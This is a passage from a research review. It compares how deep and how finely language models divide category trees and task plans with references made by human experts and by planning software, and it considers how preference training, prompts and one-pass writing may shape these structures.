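The measure that takes the whole hierarchy into account provides little information about the newer models' trees beyond the fact that they are shallow. It compares the chains of category names above each paper and gives a score of 1/(1 + cost), where every unmatched name adds 1 to the cost. If an expert chain has five names and a model's chain has three, the score cannot exceed 1/3, even if all three names match perfectly. A tree that puts every paper into a single category scores 27.49% on average, and the newer models' trees score only slightly higher, between 28.12% and 30.03%.

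Cutting the expert trees to each model's depth removes this penalty and raises the scores to between 32% and 42%. But an expert tree cut to three levels still scores 77.29% against a copy of itself whose papers were moved to random leaves. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from the models choosing different categories than the experts, not from misfiled papers.

The two human annotators worked from the same titles and abstracts as the models and built trees about as deep as the experts' (4.60 and 4.70 levels), while Kimi-K3 averaged 3.10 on the same ten surveys. This suggests that depth comes from the subject rather than from the habits of survey authors. But the annotators' instructions differed slightly from the models'. Zhang and colleagues do not list the three-level example among the materials they gave the annotators, and the protocol let the annotators choose the depth and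 number of categories.

The annotators may also not have worked independently of the published expert trees. Zhang and colleagues report that the annotators never saw those trees and had to flag any survey whose structure they remembered. Yet the one human tree printed in full sorts all 33 papers into the same seven groups as the expert tree, under slightly different names. In both trees, one group contains only a survey of knowledge graphs, filed under long-term memory. When Zhang and colleagues cut the expert trees to the depth of the second annotator's, that annotator's score stayed at 52.62%, which suggests that the annotator's trees already had the same depth as the expert trees on all ten surveys.

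The surveys are well known, and the annotators read surveys in this field, so they may have already known some of the structures without realising it. Zhang and colleagues excluded a third person's trees after checking for independence, but they compared the annotators only with one another. Until other people repeat the exercise on unfamiliar papers, the human result is weak evidence that people arrive at this depth on their own.

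A shallower tree may not be worse for its readers. To find a paper in an average expert tree, a reader makes about 3.5 choices among 2.5 headings each, and so reads about nine headings. In the older models' trees, the reader makes about two choices among 3.2 headings each and reads about seven. The model trees are therefore no slower to search, though the expert trees show more about how the topics relate.

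All 72 surveys concern language models, so other fields may differ. Zhang and colleagues tried one model on two interdisciplinary surveys, in finance and medicine, and found similar agreement with the experts. They did not report the depth of those trees.

### Used cars, Chinese history and software faults

*TaBIIC2* (d'Aquin, 2026) compares ways of building a taxonomy of about 88,000 cars from used-car adverts. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote trees with three or four levels and an average branching factor between 2.0 and 3.1. The taxonomy d'Aquin built in about 20 minutes with an interactive clustering tool had six levels and a branching factor of 3.3, so the models' trees were shallower but not wider. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the cars into two groups and each group into two again, leaving an average of 22,015 cars in each leaf.

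The models also tended to divide the cars at round numbers such as 10,000, even where these did not fit the data. Choosing a round number doesn't require examining how the cars are distributed, so this tendency suggests that the models relied partly on a general idea of how to classify cars.

d'Aquin's own taxonomy is not an expert reference. It reflects one person's decisions, including a rule against leaving more than 10,000 cars in a leaf, and d'Aquin accepts that the quality of a taxonomy is subjective. Automatic methods don't supply a natural depth either. Formal concept analysis, which forms a category from every combination of attributes that some group of cars shares, produced 9,677 categories in eight levels. The number of cars is a poor guide to the right depth, because the adverts describe them by only seven usable attributes.

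*CHisAgent* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared taxonomies of events in the Twenty-Four Histories, the official histories of ancient and imperial China. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 each built three trees in a single run, one from broad domains such as diplomacy, one from a list of event types and one from both. Every leaf is at depth 3 in eight of the nine trees and at depth 4 in the other.

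The human-made taxonomy reaches depth 5, but its average leaf is only at depth 2.73, so the models' trees have a lower maximum depth but are deeper on average. The main difference is that the models' trees are more even, as in the survey trees. Given only the eight domains, both GPT-4o and Qwen3 produced 72 leaves with an average branching factor of 3.0. Dividing each domain into three and each part into three again would give these figures, although the published total of 112 nodes is eight more than this pattern would have. Tang and colleagues do not print the prompts for these single runs, and the prompts may have prescribed the depth.

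The same models built deeper trees when software called them repeatedly. Tang and colleagues' system groups event types from the bottom up, asks a model to find missing layers, and then adds events from other sources. It reached depth 6, as did two earlier systems that use GPT-4o to build a tree layer by layer. Depth therefore depends partly on the procedure, and a tree written in one reply may be shallower than one the model would produce if asked about each branch in turn.

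Some of the added layers in Tang and colleagues' taxonomy are near-synonyms of the layers above them. One path runs from "Personnel Appointment" to "Appointment", "Nomination", and then "Position Adjustment". Specialists in Chinese history rated 50 of the taxonomy's nodes for the coherence of the path from the root, and 16 scored below 4 out of 5. GPT-5 also added levels without adding a corresponding number of useful distinctions, but it did so by isolating single papers.

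The third study fixes the shape of the taxonomies in advance, so it cannot show what shape models produce when none is specified. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, collected eight taxonomies that software engineering researchers had made of subjects such as coding errors and bug reports. They then told five models to produce taxonomies with the same number of layers, top-level categories and leaves.

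Of the human taxonomies, one has a single layer, six have two, and only one has four. Even if the root counts as a level, most have three, the same as a typical model tree in the survey experiment. So experts do not always build deep trees, and Zhang and colleagues may have selected for elaborate ones by requiring a taxonomy figure.

On the four-layer taxonomy, TnT-LLM, in which the model generates categories and then divides each of them again, produced 3.3 times as many nodes as the researchers' taxonomy. A second method, CLIMB, produced 0.9 times as many. CLIMB uses a clustering program to fix the number of leaves before the model names anything, so the model has less opportunity to exceed the target. Stating a number in the prompt was not enough to control the size of the deepest tree.

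Nakashima and colleagues also had three models sort the original material into the finished categories. They measured the models' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four-layer case, agreement on TnT-LLM's categories fell from 0.47 in the top layer to 0.37 in the bottom layer. Agreement on the human taxonomy also fell, from 0.53 to 0.43. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since two annotators who choose different branches at the top cannot choose the same leaf. Even so, anyone adding layers to a taxonomy should check that people can still apply the finest categories consistently.

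Several studies suggest that recent OpenAI models tend to divide subjects finely, whatever the subject. GPT-5.6-sol made the most leaves of the newer models in the survey experiment, ChatGPT 5.2 made by far the largest car taxonomy (66 categories, against 7 to 20 for the others), and GPT-5.2 exceeded the requested size most when using TnT-LLM. Gemini models were less consistent. They made the fewest leaves in the survey experiment and the smallest taxonomies relative to the human ones with TnT-LLM, but the two in the car study made 7 and 16 categories. The OpenAI pattern doesn't extend to older models, since GPT-4o built some of the smallest trees of Chinese events.

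### Are the trees folk-like?

These results can be compared with folk classification, in which, as Berlin described it, a few life forms lead directly to many generics. If models learn mainly from ordinary writing, they might organise a subject in the same shallow way, while specialists add the levels their work requires.

The comparison works best for the middle of the tree. In the survey experiment, most of the newer models made more leaves than the experts but placed fewer headings above them. The folk hypothesis would predict this shortage of intermediate groupings. Finer knowledge alone would not explain the experts' trees, because Tanaka and Taylor found that expertise makes specific categories easier to use, which would suggest more leaves, but these experts used fewer.

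Model trees differ from folk ones in other respects. A life form in a folk classification may have 80 generics beneath it, whereas a heading in a model tree has about three parts. Folk classifications are also uneven, since only some generics have named kinds beneath them. The published expert trees and the human taxonomy of Chinese events share this unevenness, but the model trees mostly lack it. Their regular three-level structure looks more like a standard outline than folk knowledge, and it resembles the flat plans that models write for tasks.

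The other half of the hypothesis, that experts build deep trees, holds for surveys of language-model research but not for most of the software engineering taxonomies. The depth of an expert tree seems to depend on its field and purpose. A taxonomy that structures a long survey can have more levels than one that people use to label bug reports, which has to be easy to apply.

Under the folk hypothesis, a tree's leaves should also correspond to the categories people in the field name most readily, such as "machine translation" for a language researcher. Shape alone cannot test this, and nobody appears to have checked it for any of these trees. If GPT-5.6-sol's 28 leaves and Gemini-3.1-Pro's 11 come from the same surveys, they are unlikely all to be at one preferred level, so the hypothesis could be true of some models at most. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that models tend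 to divide every branch the same small number of times when they build a category tree in one reply.

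## Number of steps and levels in plans made by language models

Models make shallow, even category trees, but this doesn't guarantee that their plans have the same shape. The most detailed comparison of plan shapes, from legal work, found the same pattern. Most other studies count only the steps in a flat list, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a step.

### Setting up a small business

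Das and colleagues interviewed senior law faculty and law students to build a plan for forming a small business. The plan runs from the first client meeting to the operating agreement, the contract that sets out who owns and runs the company. Its five top-level subtasks are gathering information, deciding what to recommend, writing a memo to the client, drafting the agreement and, where relevant, assessing tax. The researchers also asked two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to plan the same work.

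| | Human plan | Model plan |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level subtasks | 5 | 10 |
| Levels below each subtask | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Branches per subtask | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Nodes below each subtask | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Total items, including subtasks | 49 | 48 |

The last row follows from the others. The model plan has as many items as the human one, but divides them among twice as many subtasks and has no intermediate layers.

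All 38 items below the model's subtasks are leaves. The human plan has 44 items below its subtasks, but it averages 3.6 levels below each subtask, so at least 13 of those items must be intermediate headings and at most 31 can be leaves. The model's plan therefore has more leaves, and they are probably somewhat smaller. Its subtasks are smaller too, because several of them often correspond to one human subtask. Das and colleagues, however, describe the model plan as coarser because of this correspondence.

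The number of nodes below each subtask also varies much less in the model's plan, with a standard deviation of 0.4 compared with 2.6 in the human plan. The table reports no variation in the number of subtasks, so it seems to compare one human plan with one model plan. A single model plan with ten subtasks, eight containing four steps and two containing three, would give exactly the published figures.

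The prompt does not obviously explain why the plan was flat. Its example format had three levels, with two "sub-sub-tasks" under one of the sub-tasks, but the model's plan stopped at the second level. However, the prompt was for a "high-level" plan that would suit any business, which may have discouraged detail.

The bigger problem is that several people contributed to the human plan over a series of interviews, whereas a model wrote its plan in one reply. It would be fairer to compare the model's plan with plans that individual lawyers wrote in one sitting. The students used only 53% of the human plan's steps on average when they worked through ten client scenarios, and Das and colleagues suggest that the section on drafting the agreement may be too detailed. Some of the plan's depth may therefore come from an effort to cover every case. The study also covers only one legal task and two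 models that are now old.

The model plan left out some steps that were in the human plan, such as consulting colleagues and identifying gaps in one's own knowledge. Lawyers do both in almost any kind of work. These omissions therefore fit the prediction that models trained on human text will leave out steps that similar tasks share, but two examples are too few to confirm it.

In a second test, the models worked through the same ten scenarios by choosing what to do next at each point, without doing the work itself. They used 78% of the steps in their own plan. Given the human plan, they returned to earlier steps an average of 0.4 times per scenario, compared with 13.4 times for the students. Of the two models, o1 took the subtasks in the planned order in every scenario and covered 85% of the tax steps, although the scenarios involved little tax. DeepSeek-R1 covered 19% of the tax steps,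 and the students covered 39%.

The set-up encouraged this rigidity, because each prompt contained the plan and the next step the model had just suggested. Das and colleagues accept that the prompting may explain part of the result. If models follow their plans this closely in practice, mistakes in the original division will tend to go uncorrected.

### Short tasks

On tasks that need only a few steps, models usually write more steps than the reference plan contains. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) tested Qwen-2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, on 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent might fetch a key and unlock a door. The model's plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the researchers' own plans.

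Despite their length, the model's plans covered only 54.8% of the reference subgoals, and an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the reference. The scoring exaggerates both problems. It counted a match only if the model's subgoal contained at least half the main words of the reference subgoal, so a paraphrase could count as both a missing subgoal and an unnecessary one. But some of the difference is real, since the model wrote steps such as "Turn left to face the wall" where the reference had "go to the key". The prompt allowed up to 12 subgoals, and this limit may have led the model to write longer plans.

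The smaller steps caused a problem when the researchers used the plans to guide a learning agent. Their software moved to the next subgoal when an event in the game matched a phrase such as "pick up" or "unlock the door". The model's subgoals never matched, so the agent stayed on the first one in all three runs. A plan with sensible steps can therefore fail because the steps are at a different level from those the executor is designed to handle.

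*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared model plans with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. The models planned each task once in plain language and once in PDDL, a formal notation in which steps look like commands, such as (filter_by_price "low"). The human plans averaged 3.04 steps.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-nano |
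|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per plan, plain language | 3.63 | 4.89 | 5.51 |
| Steps per plan, PDDL | 3.19 | 3.70 | 4.39 |
| Human steps split into several, plain language | 18.5% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Human steps split into several, PDDL | 16.1% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing, plain language | 11.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Human steps missing, PDDL | 12.4% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

In one case, the human step was to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list. GPT-5-nano split this into two steps, opening the activity's page and then saving the activity to the list.

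Dividing the work more finely accounts for only part of the extra length. In GPT-5-nano's plain-language plans, 29.4% of the steps matched no human step. That is about 1.6 steps per plan, or roughly two-thirds of the difference between the model's 5.51 steps and the human reference's 3.04. These unmatched steps were often checks, reports or fallbacks, such as what to do if a search found nothing.

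The human plans used for comparison are also unusually short. They began as "key nodes", the points that an expert thought any successful attempt had to pass through. GPT-5-nano turned these into sentences, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A list of necessary checkpoints will tend to be shorter than a plan written for another person to follow. GPT-5-nano also judged which steps matched. The researchers checked its reliability on other judgements but do not report a check on this one.

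The prompt also affected the number of steps. It specified "atomic" steps, which favours small ones, but its example of a good plan had three steps, which favours short plans. Switching from plain language to PDDL shortened the plans by 12% to 24% with the same tasks and models. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the notation may not be the only cause.

Extra steps sometimes helped. When Aghzal and colleagues had an agent carry out GPT-5-nano's plans, 68% of the splits in plain-language plans and 73% of those in PDDL plans made an unworkable step workable. Other splits made workable steps harder to carry out. Overall, agents did best with human plans and nearly as well with PDDL plans. Even with human plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, so the difficulty of using websites hides much of the effect of planning.

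Plans from an exact planner are a less arbitrary reference for step counts. Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, generated 2,296 easy workflow problems in which a model had to call software services in a workable order and ask the user for missing information. Optimal plans had at most 8 steps. The models' plans had up to 32, but fewer than 1% had more than 10. These ranges alone are weak evidence about bias, since a few failures can produce the extremes.

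On problems that had a solution, Llama-3.1-405B produced a valid plan 85% of the time and an optimal one 69% of the time, so about a fifth of its valid plans were longer than necessary. Switching between a verbose and a concise prompt changed the distribution of plan lengths for most models, but not for this one or DeepSeek-V3. Kang tested only open models, all now old. The problems involved at most five services, so the results cannot show whether plan length keeps pace with larger tasks.

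### Long tasks

On long tasks, the models' plans are usually too short. In *LLM-BabyBench*, Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025) gave seven models written descriptions of grid worlds with up to nine rooms, including the position of every object and door. For each mission, such as opening one door and then moving a ball, a model had to write a complete list of subgoals using only five kinds: go next to something, open, close, pick up and drop.

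The reference came from OmniBot, a program that solves every mission by adding subgoals as it meets obstacles. OmniBot also carried out the models' lists, first when it could add missing subgoals and then when it could not. When it could not add subgoals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 92% of attempts at missions needing one or two subgoals, 58% at three or four, 21% at five or six, and 5% at seven to nine. No model succeeded on any of the 19 missions that needed ten or more. When OmniBot could add subgoals, the models succeeded on 53% to 72% of attempts at those 19 missions, so they had often understood the goal.

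OmniBot used an average of 13.4 subgoals on the 19 long missions. Most of the models used far fewer.

| | Average subgoals | Lists shorter than OmniBot's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.1 | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.8 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.5 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.5 | 100% |

In one mission that took OmniBot 20 subgoals, Kimi K2.5 listed six, none of which was to open any of the grid's eight doors. OmniBot added 17 subgoals and still failed to finish. In another 20-subgoal mission, GPT-5.4 listed five and included only the door that the instructions mentioned. The models tended to leave out doors that were merely on the route, so across the long missions they supplied 57% of the necessary pick-ups but only 23% of the door openings.

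Ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain this, at least for the stronger models. Malek and colleagues asked models to predict where sequences of at least 26 moves would end, and Kimi K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77%.

The complete failure on long missions makes the plans look worse than they are. OmniBot always puts an object down once it has finished with it, and a list that omits this step counts as incomplete, although the prompt doesn't include this requirement. The prompt was also ambiguous about whether "go next to" should name the object's position or the square beside it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the unintended reading in 41% of the relevant steps, which often left the agent one square too far away to act. This may help explain why its lists failed even though they were almost as long as OmniBot's, and it shows that a plan can have about the right number of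 steps and still be wrong.

Malek and colleagues warn against comparing the lists directly, because OmniBot can react to obstacles while a model has to plan for them in advance. The figure of 13.4 therefore measures the size of the missions, not the exact number of subgoals a good list would contain.

A short list of steps may be coarse rather than incomplete. "Go to the ball" is a reasonable instruction for someone who knows how to open doors, and OmniBot can follow it if it is allowed to add subgoals. An executor that takes the same list literally will fail. To tell whether a model has divided a task too coarsely, researchers have to specify what the executor can do without instructions.

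The models' plans did grow with the task in a separate test that fixed the size of a step. A model had to list every turn and step forward needed to reach a ball, and the average solution grew from 6.6 actions on the smallest grids to 24.4 on the largest. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 99.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 60.8% on the largest, and its successful plans stayed close to the shortest possible length at every size. Most of its plans therefore lengthened roughly in proportion to the task, so it was not limited to a fixed number of steps.

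### Is there a typical middle count?

Taken together, the results suggest that models drift towards lists of about five to ten items, whatever the task requires.

| | Model | Reference count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (Aghzal and colleagues) | GPT-5-nano, plain language | 3.04 | 5.51 |
| MiniGrid (Hounwanou and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5 14B | about 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Top-level legal subtasks (Das and colleagues) | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 10 |
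| Long grid missions (Malek and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Long grid missions (Malek and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | 13.4 | 5.5 |

Such a tendency would be a harmful structural bias, but these comparisons cannot establish that it exists because the rows differ in model, prompt and counting method.

The two Qwen results show that the combination can be misleading. Both come from the same family of models and from related grid worlds, since the one that Malek and colleagues used is built on MiniGrid. A line through the two points on a logarithmic scale has a slope of about −0.3, more plausibly because the two tests allowed different steps than because Qwen models write fewer steps for larger tasks. In the first test, the model could write anything and counted turning left as a subgoal, which was not among the five kinds of step permitted in the second.

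Whether a plan seems to have too many or too few steps depends just as much on the reference it is compared with. GPT-5-nano's average of 5.51 steps is too many compared with the 3.04 human checkpoints, but too few compared with the average of 7.08 actions that the agent following the human plans took on the websites. OmniBot's count includes obstacles met along the way, while the web study's reference leaves out most such details. If short tasks have a sparse reference and long tasks have a detailed one, a model will appear to favor a middle number of steps even if its level of detail never changes.

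Choosing missions by the number of steps in their reference lists adds to the effect. Some missions fall into the group with ten or more steps partly because OmniBot's habits, such as putting objects down, add steps to the reference list. The models' lists will tend to look short by comparison.

The grid missions are a better test than the combined table because the same models received the same kind of prompt for missions of different lengths. Malek and colleagues report average list lengths only for the longest missions, so the slopes can only be estimated roughly. Suppose that missions needing one or two subgoals average 1.5 subgoals, both in the reference and in each model's lists. The slope from these missions to the longest ones would then be 0.95 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.68 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-72B. If the models add unnecessary subgoals to their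 shortest lists, the true slopes are lower.

These figures would rule out a fixed count. They would also point to a different bias from a pull towards the middle. In the notation of the slope test, log m = a + β log r, the model's count equals the reference count where

r = exp(a / (1 − β))

The model writes too many parts below this point and too few above it. A bias towards seven items would put the crossing point near seven. In the calculation above, it is at 1.5, so the lists are not too long for small missions, but they fall further short as missions grow.

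Chen and colleagues provide some evidence against padding on short tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced three steps for each of their 20 three-operation arithmetic problems when told to decompose them. A strong tendency towards seven steps would have produced more. However, the brackets in each problem showed its structure, so the model did not have to decide how finely to divide it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also stayed close to the reference on websites, with 3.63 steps in plain language and 3.19 in PDDL.

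The missing doors suggest that the number of steps may instead follow the wording of the request. A mission that mentions a box, a red door and a ball gives a model three things to write steps about, however many other doors are in the way. Requests for large tasks are often no longer than requests for small ones, so a model that worked this way would write lists of similar length for both. Its plans would have a typical number of steps even if the model had no preference for any particular number.

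### A test within one model

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the amount of work independently of the wording. Grid worlds make this easy, because adding rooms and closed doors lengthens the solution without changing the mission. The table uses invented numbers to show what three explanations predict, assuming that a model guided by the wording writes two steps for every goal the mission mentions.

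| | 2 goals mentioned, 4 steps needed | 2 goals mentioned, 32 steps needed | 8 goals mentioned, 32 steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count follows the task | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Count stays near a typical value | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Count follows the wording | 4 | 4 | 16 |

As in any fair slope test, the prompt should leave the number of steps open, and its wording should vary. It should also state exactly what the executor can do unaided, so that it is clear whether the plan has to mention doors.

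A small study would be enough. Suppose it has 100 tasks, 20 each needing 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and that the model's step counts typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 around the fitted line. The standard error of the slope would then be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from 0 or 1. Running the same task many times would not substitute for more tasks, because the model's count for a given task may be consistently too high or consistently too low.

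Researchers should also let the models nest their steps, and count the top-level parts and the lowest-level steps separately. In the legal comparison, the model plan had twice as many top-level subtasks as the human one but almost the same number of items overall, so a study that counted only one level would have missed either the difference or the similarity. Researchers should also record omissions, since a list can be short because its steps are large or because some of the work is missing.

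Grid worlds have exact solutions but include few of the familiar activities that people use to describe everyday work. A second set of tasks could be jobs such as organising events of different sizes, with several experts independently dividing each job for the same executor. If a model's slope were near 1 in the grid worlds but well below 1 on these jobs, the bias would depend on the kind of task, and no single correction would suit both.

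The study would also need current models, because none of the plans counted here came from a model released in late 2026. One model's result also can't stand in for another's, because the number of subgoals on the long grid missions ranged from 5.5 to 12.0 across models.

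## Where the preferences come from and how far they can be changed

A model's plans may have a characteristic shape because of the text it learned from, later training on people's preferences, its prompt, or the fact that it writes a plan from top to bottom in one reply. These causes can act together, but each would have different effects.

| Possible cause | Shape it predicts | What should change the shape |
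|---|---|---|
| Instructional text | Familiar list lengths and few levels, in all models that learned from the web | Asking for another kind of document |
| Preference training | Longer lists, or less varied ones, than the same model wrote before this training | Different raters or rewards |
| Writing in one pass | An early list of headings, with every branch equally deep | Asking about each branch in turn |
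| The prompt | Counts close to the limits and examples it contains | Rewording it |

### Habits of instructional text

An article on wikiHow, a large how-to website, usually has a few methods or parts, each with a list of steps. A step that needs more explanation may have its own article. *Show Me More Details* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) built deeper hierarchies by linking steps to such articles. For example, it linked "purchase a camera", a step in making videos, to a guide on choosing a camera. The site as a whole therefore contains deep plans, although each page is shallow. A model that learned to write one page at a time might write shallow plans even if it could divide every step further.

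This would explain why models build shallow category trees, and why the model plan in *LawFlow* had ten headings with three or four steps under each. Text that all the models share could account for the similar depth of the category trees, but not for the large differences in their number of leaves, which must come from something specific to each model.

No published study appears to have compared the number of steps in how-to articles with the number in model plans. A more direct test would compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the assistant built from it. If the base model already writes about seven steps for tasks of every size, the tendency doesn't depend on preference training.

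### Training on human preferences

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores higher. The assistant can therefore learn to produce whatever raters like, even when they like it for the wrong reasons.

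One such thing is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training. Raters also like certain formats. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured answers with lists, bold text and similar features. A plan with ten items is usually longer than one with four and may look more thorough, so these biases could teach a model to add steps. The checks and fallbacks in GPT-5-nano's web plans fit this account, but the short lists that most models wrote for long grid missions do not. A model can also lengthen a plan by explaining each step more fully instead of adding steps.

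A second bias favours the familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people prefer typical text even when it is no better, and writes the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r_true is the answer's real quality. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to this answer before preference training, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The researchers estimated α from human ratings of answers matched for correctness, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

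Preference training normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the first factor makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model divides a task into five parts 40% of the time, seven parts 30%, ten parts 20% and three parts 10%, and all these plans are equally good. If we treat each count as a single answer, an exponent of 3 changes the shares to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

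This sharpening reduces the variety of answers to one prompt, but it could also reduce how much the number of parts increases with the size of the task. Suppose seven parts is the most common choice for both a small task and a large one, but the base model sometimes writes twenty for the large one. Sharpening removes most of the twenty-part answers, so the average counts for the two tasks move closer together. If the most common count already increases with task size, sharpening will preserve that increase.

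The two biases can also conflict, because length bias favours long answers while the typicality term tends to favour short ones. A longer answer usually has a lower total probability, since each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below one.

None of these three studies measured how models divide tasks or goals into parts. *Verbalized Sampling* tested creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and the generation of training data. Its remedy, asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Researchers could ask for several plans in the same way and see whether less common numbers of parts reappear.

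### Writing the plan in one pass

A model writes a reply from beginning to end and can't go back to change an earlier heading. If it opens a conference plan with "programme, venue, participants" and streaming later turns out to need its own team, it has to put streaming under one of those headings or add it at the end. Models that work branch by branch should do better. The deeper taxonomies of Chinese history that came from repeated calls fit this prediction, but Tang and colleagues' system also included prompts for missing layers, which encourage depth whatever the order of writing.

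In *TaxoBench*, extra reasoning made little difference to tree depth for most of the newer models. This suggests that writing in one pass is not the main cause of shallow trees, since reasoning models can draft and revise a plan before they reply. However, the models may not use that opportunity to revise.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models plan the same 134 simulated household tasks in several ways. In one condition, the model wrote a fixed list of steps before starting. In another, it could revise the rest of the list after each step, and in a third, it divided the task into a hierarchy.

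| Average number of steps or leaves per task | Fixed list | Revisable list | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.9 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 6.2 | 3.8 | 13.2 |

Committing to a list in advance made plans longer, perhaps because the models had to allow for things they could otherwise deal with as they arose. The steps may also differ in size between conditions. The form of the plan affected the number of parts more than the choice of model did, and asking for a hierarchy roughly doubled that number.

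### Limits set by the designer

Software that runs agents often restricts the shape of a plan. Oota and colleagues, for example, set maximums of 8 steps, 4 branches and a depth of 3 on all four of their benchmarks. When the models chose the form of the plan, their plans averaged 4.6 to 7.6 parts on household tasks, web tasks and software repairs. These averages don't show that models generally prefer five to eight parts, because the settings left little room for long lists, although a few plans had more than ten parts.

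A moderate number of steps may also be correct. Expert demonstrations of the household tasks average 5.9 steps, almost the same as the models' fixed lists. The average ranges from 3.8 steps for examining an object under a lamp to 8.7 for putting away two objects. Oota and colleagues don't report the models' plan lengths for each kind of task, so the similar overall averages don't show whether the models write longer plans for tasks that need more steps.

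A minimum can also distort the number of subtasks. Suppose the prompt for an orchestrator, the model that assigns work to others, requires two to eight subtasks and allows each to be divided once more into up to eight parts. The orchestrator can't leave a simple task whole, and it can't divide a large one into more than 64 parts. For very simple or very large tasks, the count would reflect these limits instead of the task, whatever the model would have preferred.

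The number of subtasks can also be limited indirectly. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo et al., 2026) trains robots by rewarding them for completing subtasks that a language model has listed. The prompt doesn't specify how many to list, but it requires each subtask to be one "atomic" event that software can check, worded in a fixed form such as "open" or "grasp" followed by an object. It also tells the model to include intermediate events such as grasping. A filter then removes any subtask that the simulator can't detect reliably or that doesn't indicate progress. The 16 kitchen tasks end up with one to four rewarded subtasks each, with an average of 2.4. The model, the prompt and the filter all affect that number, so it can't be taken as the model's preference.

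Examples in a prompt can also change the form of plan a model chooses. Oota and colleagues showed models sample tasks, each paired with a suitable form of plan, before asking them to choose a form for a new task. With reasoning turned on, the examples raised DeepSeek-V4's success on household tasks from 66% to 81%, but they made almost no difference to task completion on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Without examples, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose a form did worse than using the single best form for every task. One of the forms has an advantage because it tries several complete plans and keeps the best result.

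### Changing the decomposer

If preferences differ between models, replacing the model that writes the plan should change the result. Yin and colleagues tested this by replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, and retraining the robot with the same settings.

| Robot success by task length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 simulator steps (3 tasks) | 63.0% | 59.3% |
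| 1,000–1,400 steps (5 tasks) | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| 1,400–2,900 steps (8 tasks) | 37.6% | 31.2% |
| All 16 tasks | 49.1% | 45.7% |

The smaller model's subtasks lowered the overall score by 3.4 points but slightly improved results on the middle group. Yin and colleagues conclude that the quality of the decomposition matters. The drop is larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the original robot, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. But those evaluations all used the same trained robot, and retraining it with the same subtasks might also have changed the score.

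The experiment doesn't show what was wrong with the smaller model's decompositions. It may have divided the tasks too finely or too coarsely, put subtasks in the wrong order, or left some out, and Yin and colleagues don't report how many subtasks it proposed. Even with the smaller decomposer, the robot did better than the best competing method's 41.5%, so most of the benefit of rewarding subtasks didn't depend on the stronger model.

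### Training a model when to divide

Developers can also train the model that divides the tasks. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide whether to divide a task and which model should do each part. For each question, it can answer directly or write a plan. The plan lists subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to a worker model and a skill, such as searching the web or running code. The prompt doesn't set the number of subtasks. After seeing the workers' results, the trained model can answer or plan again.

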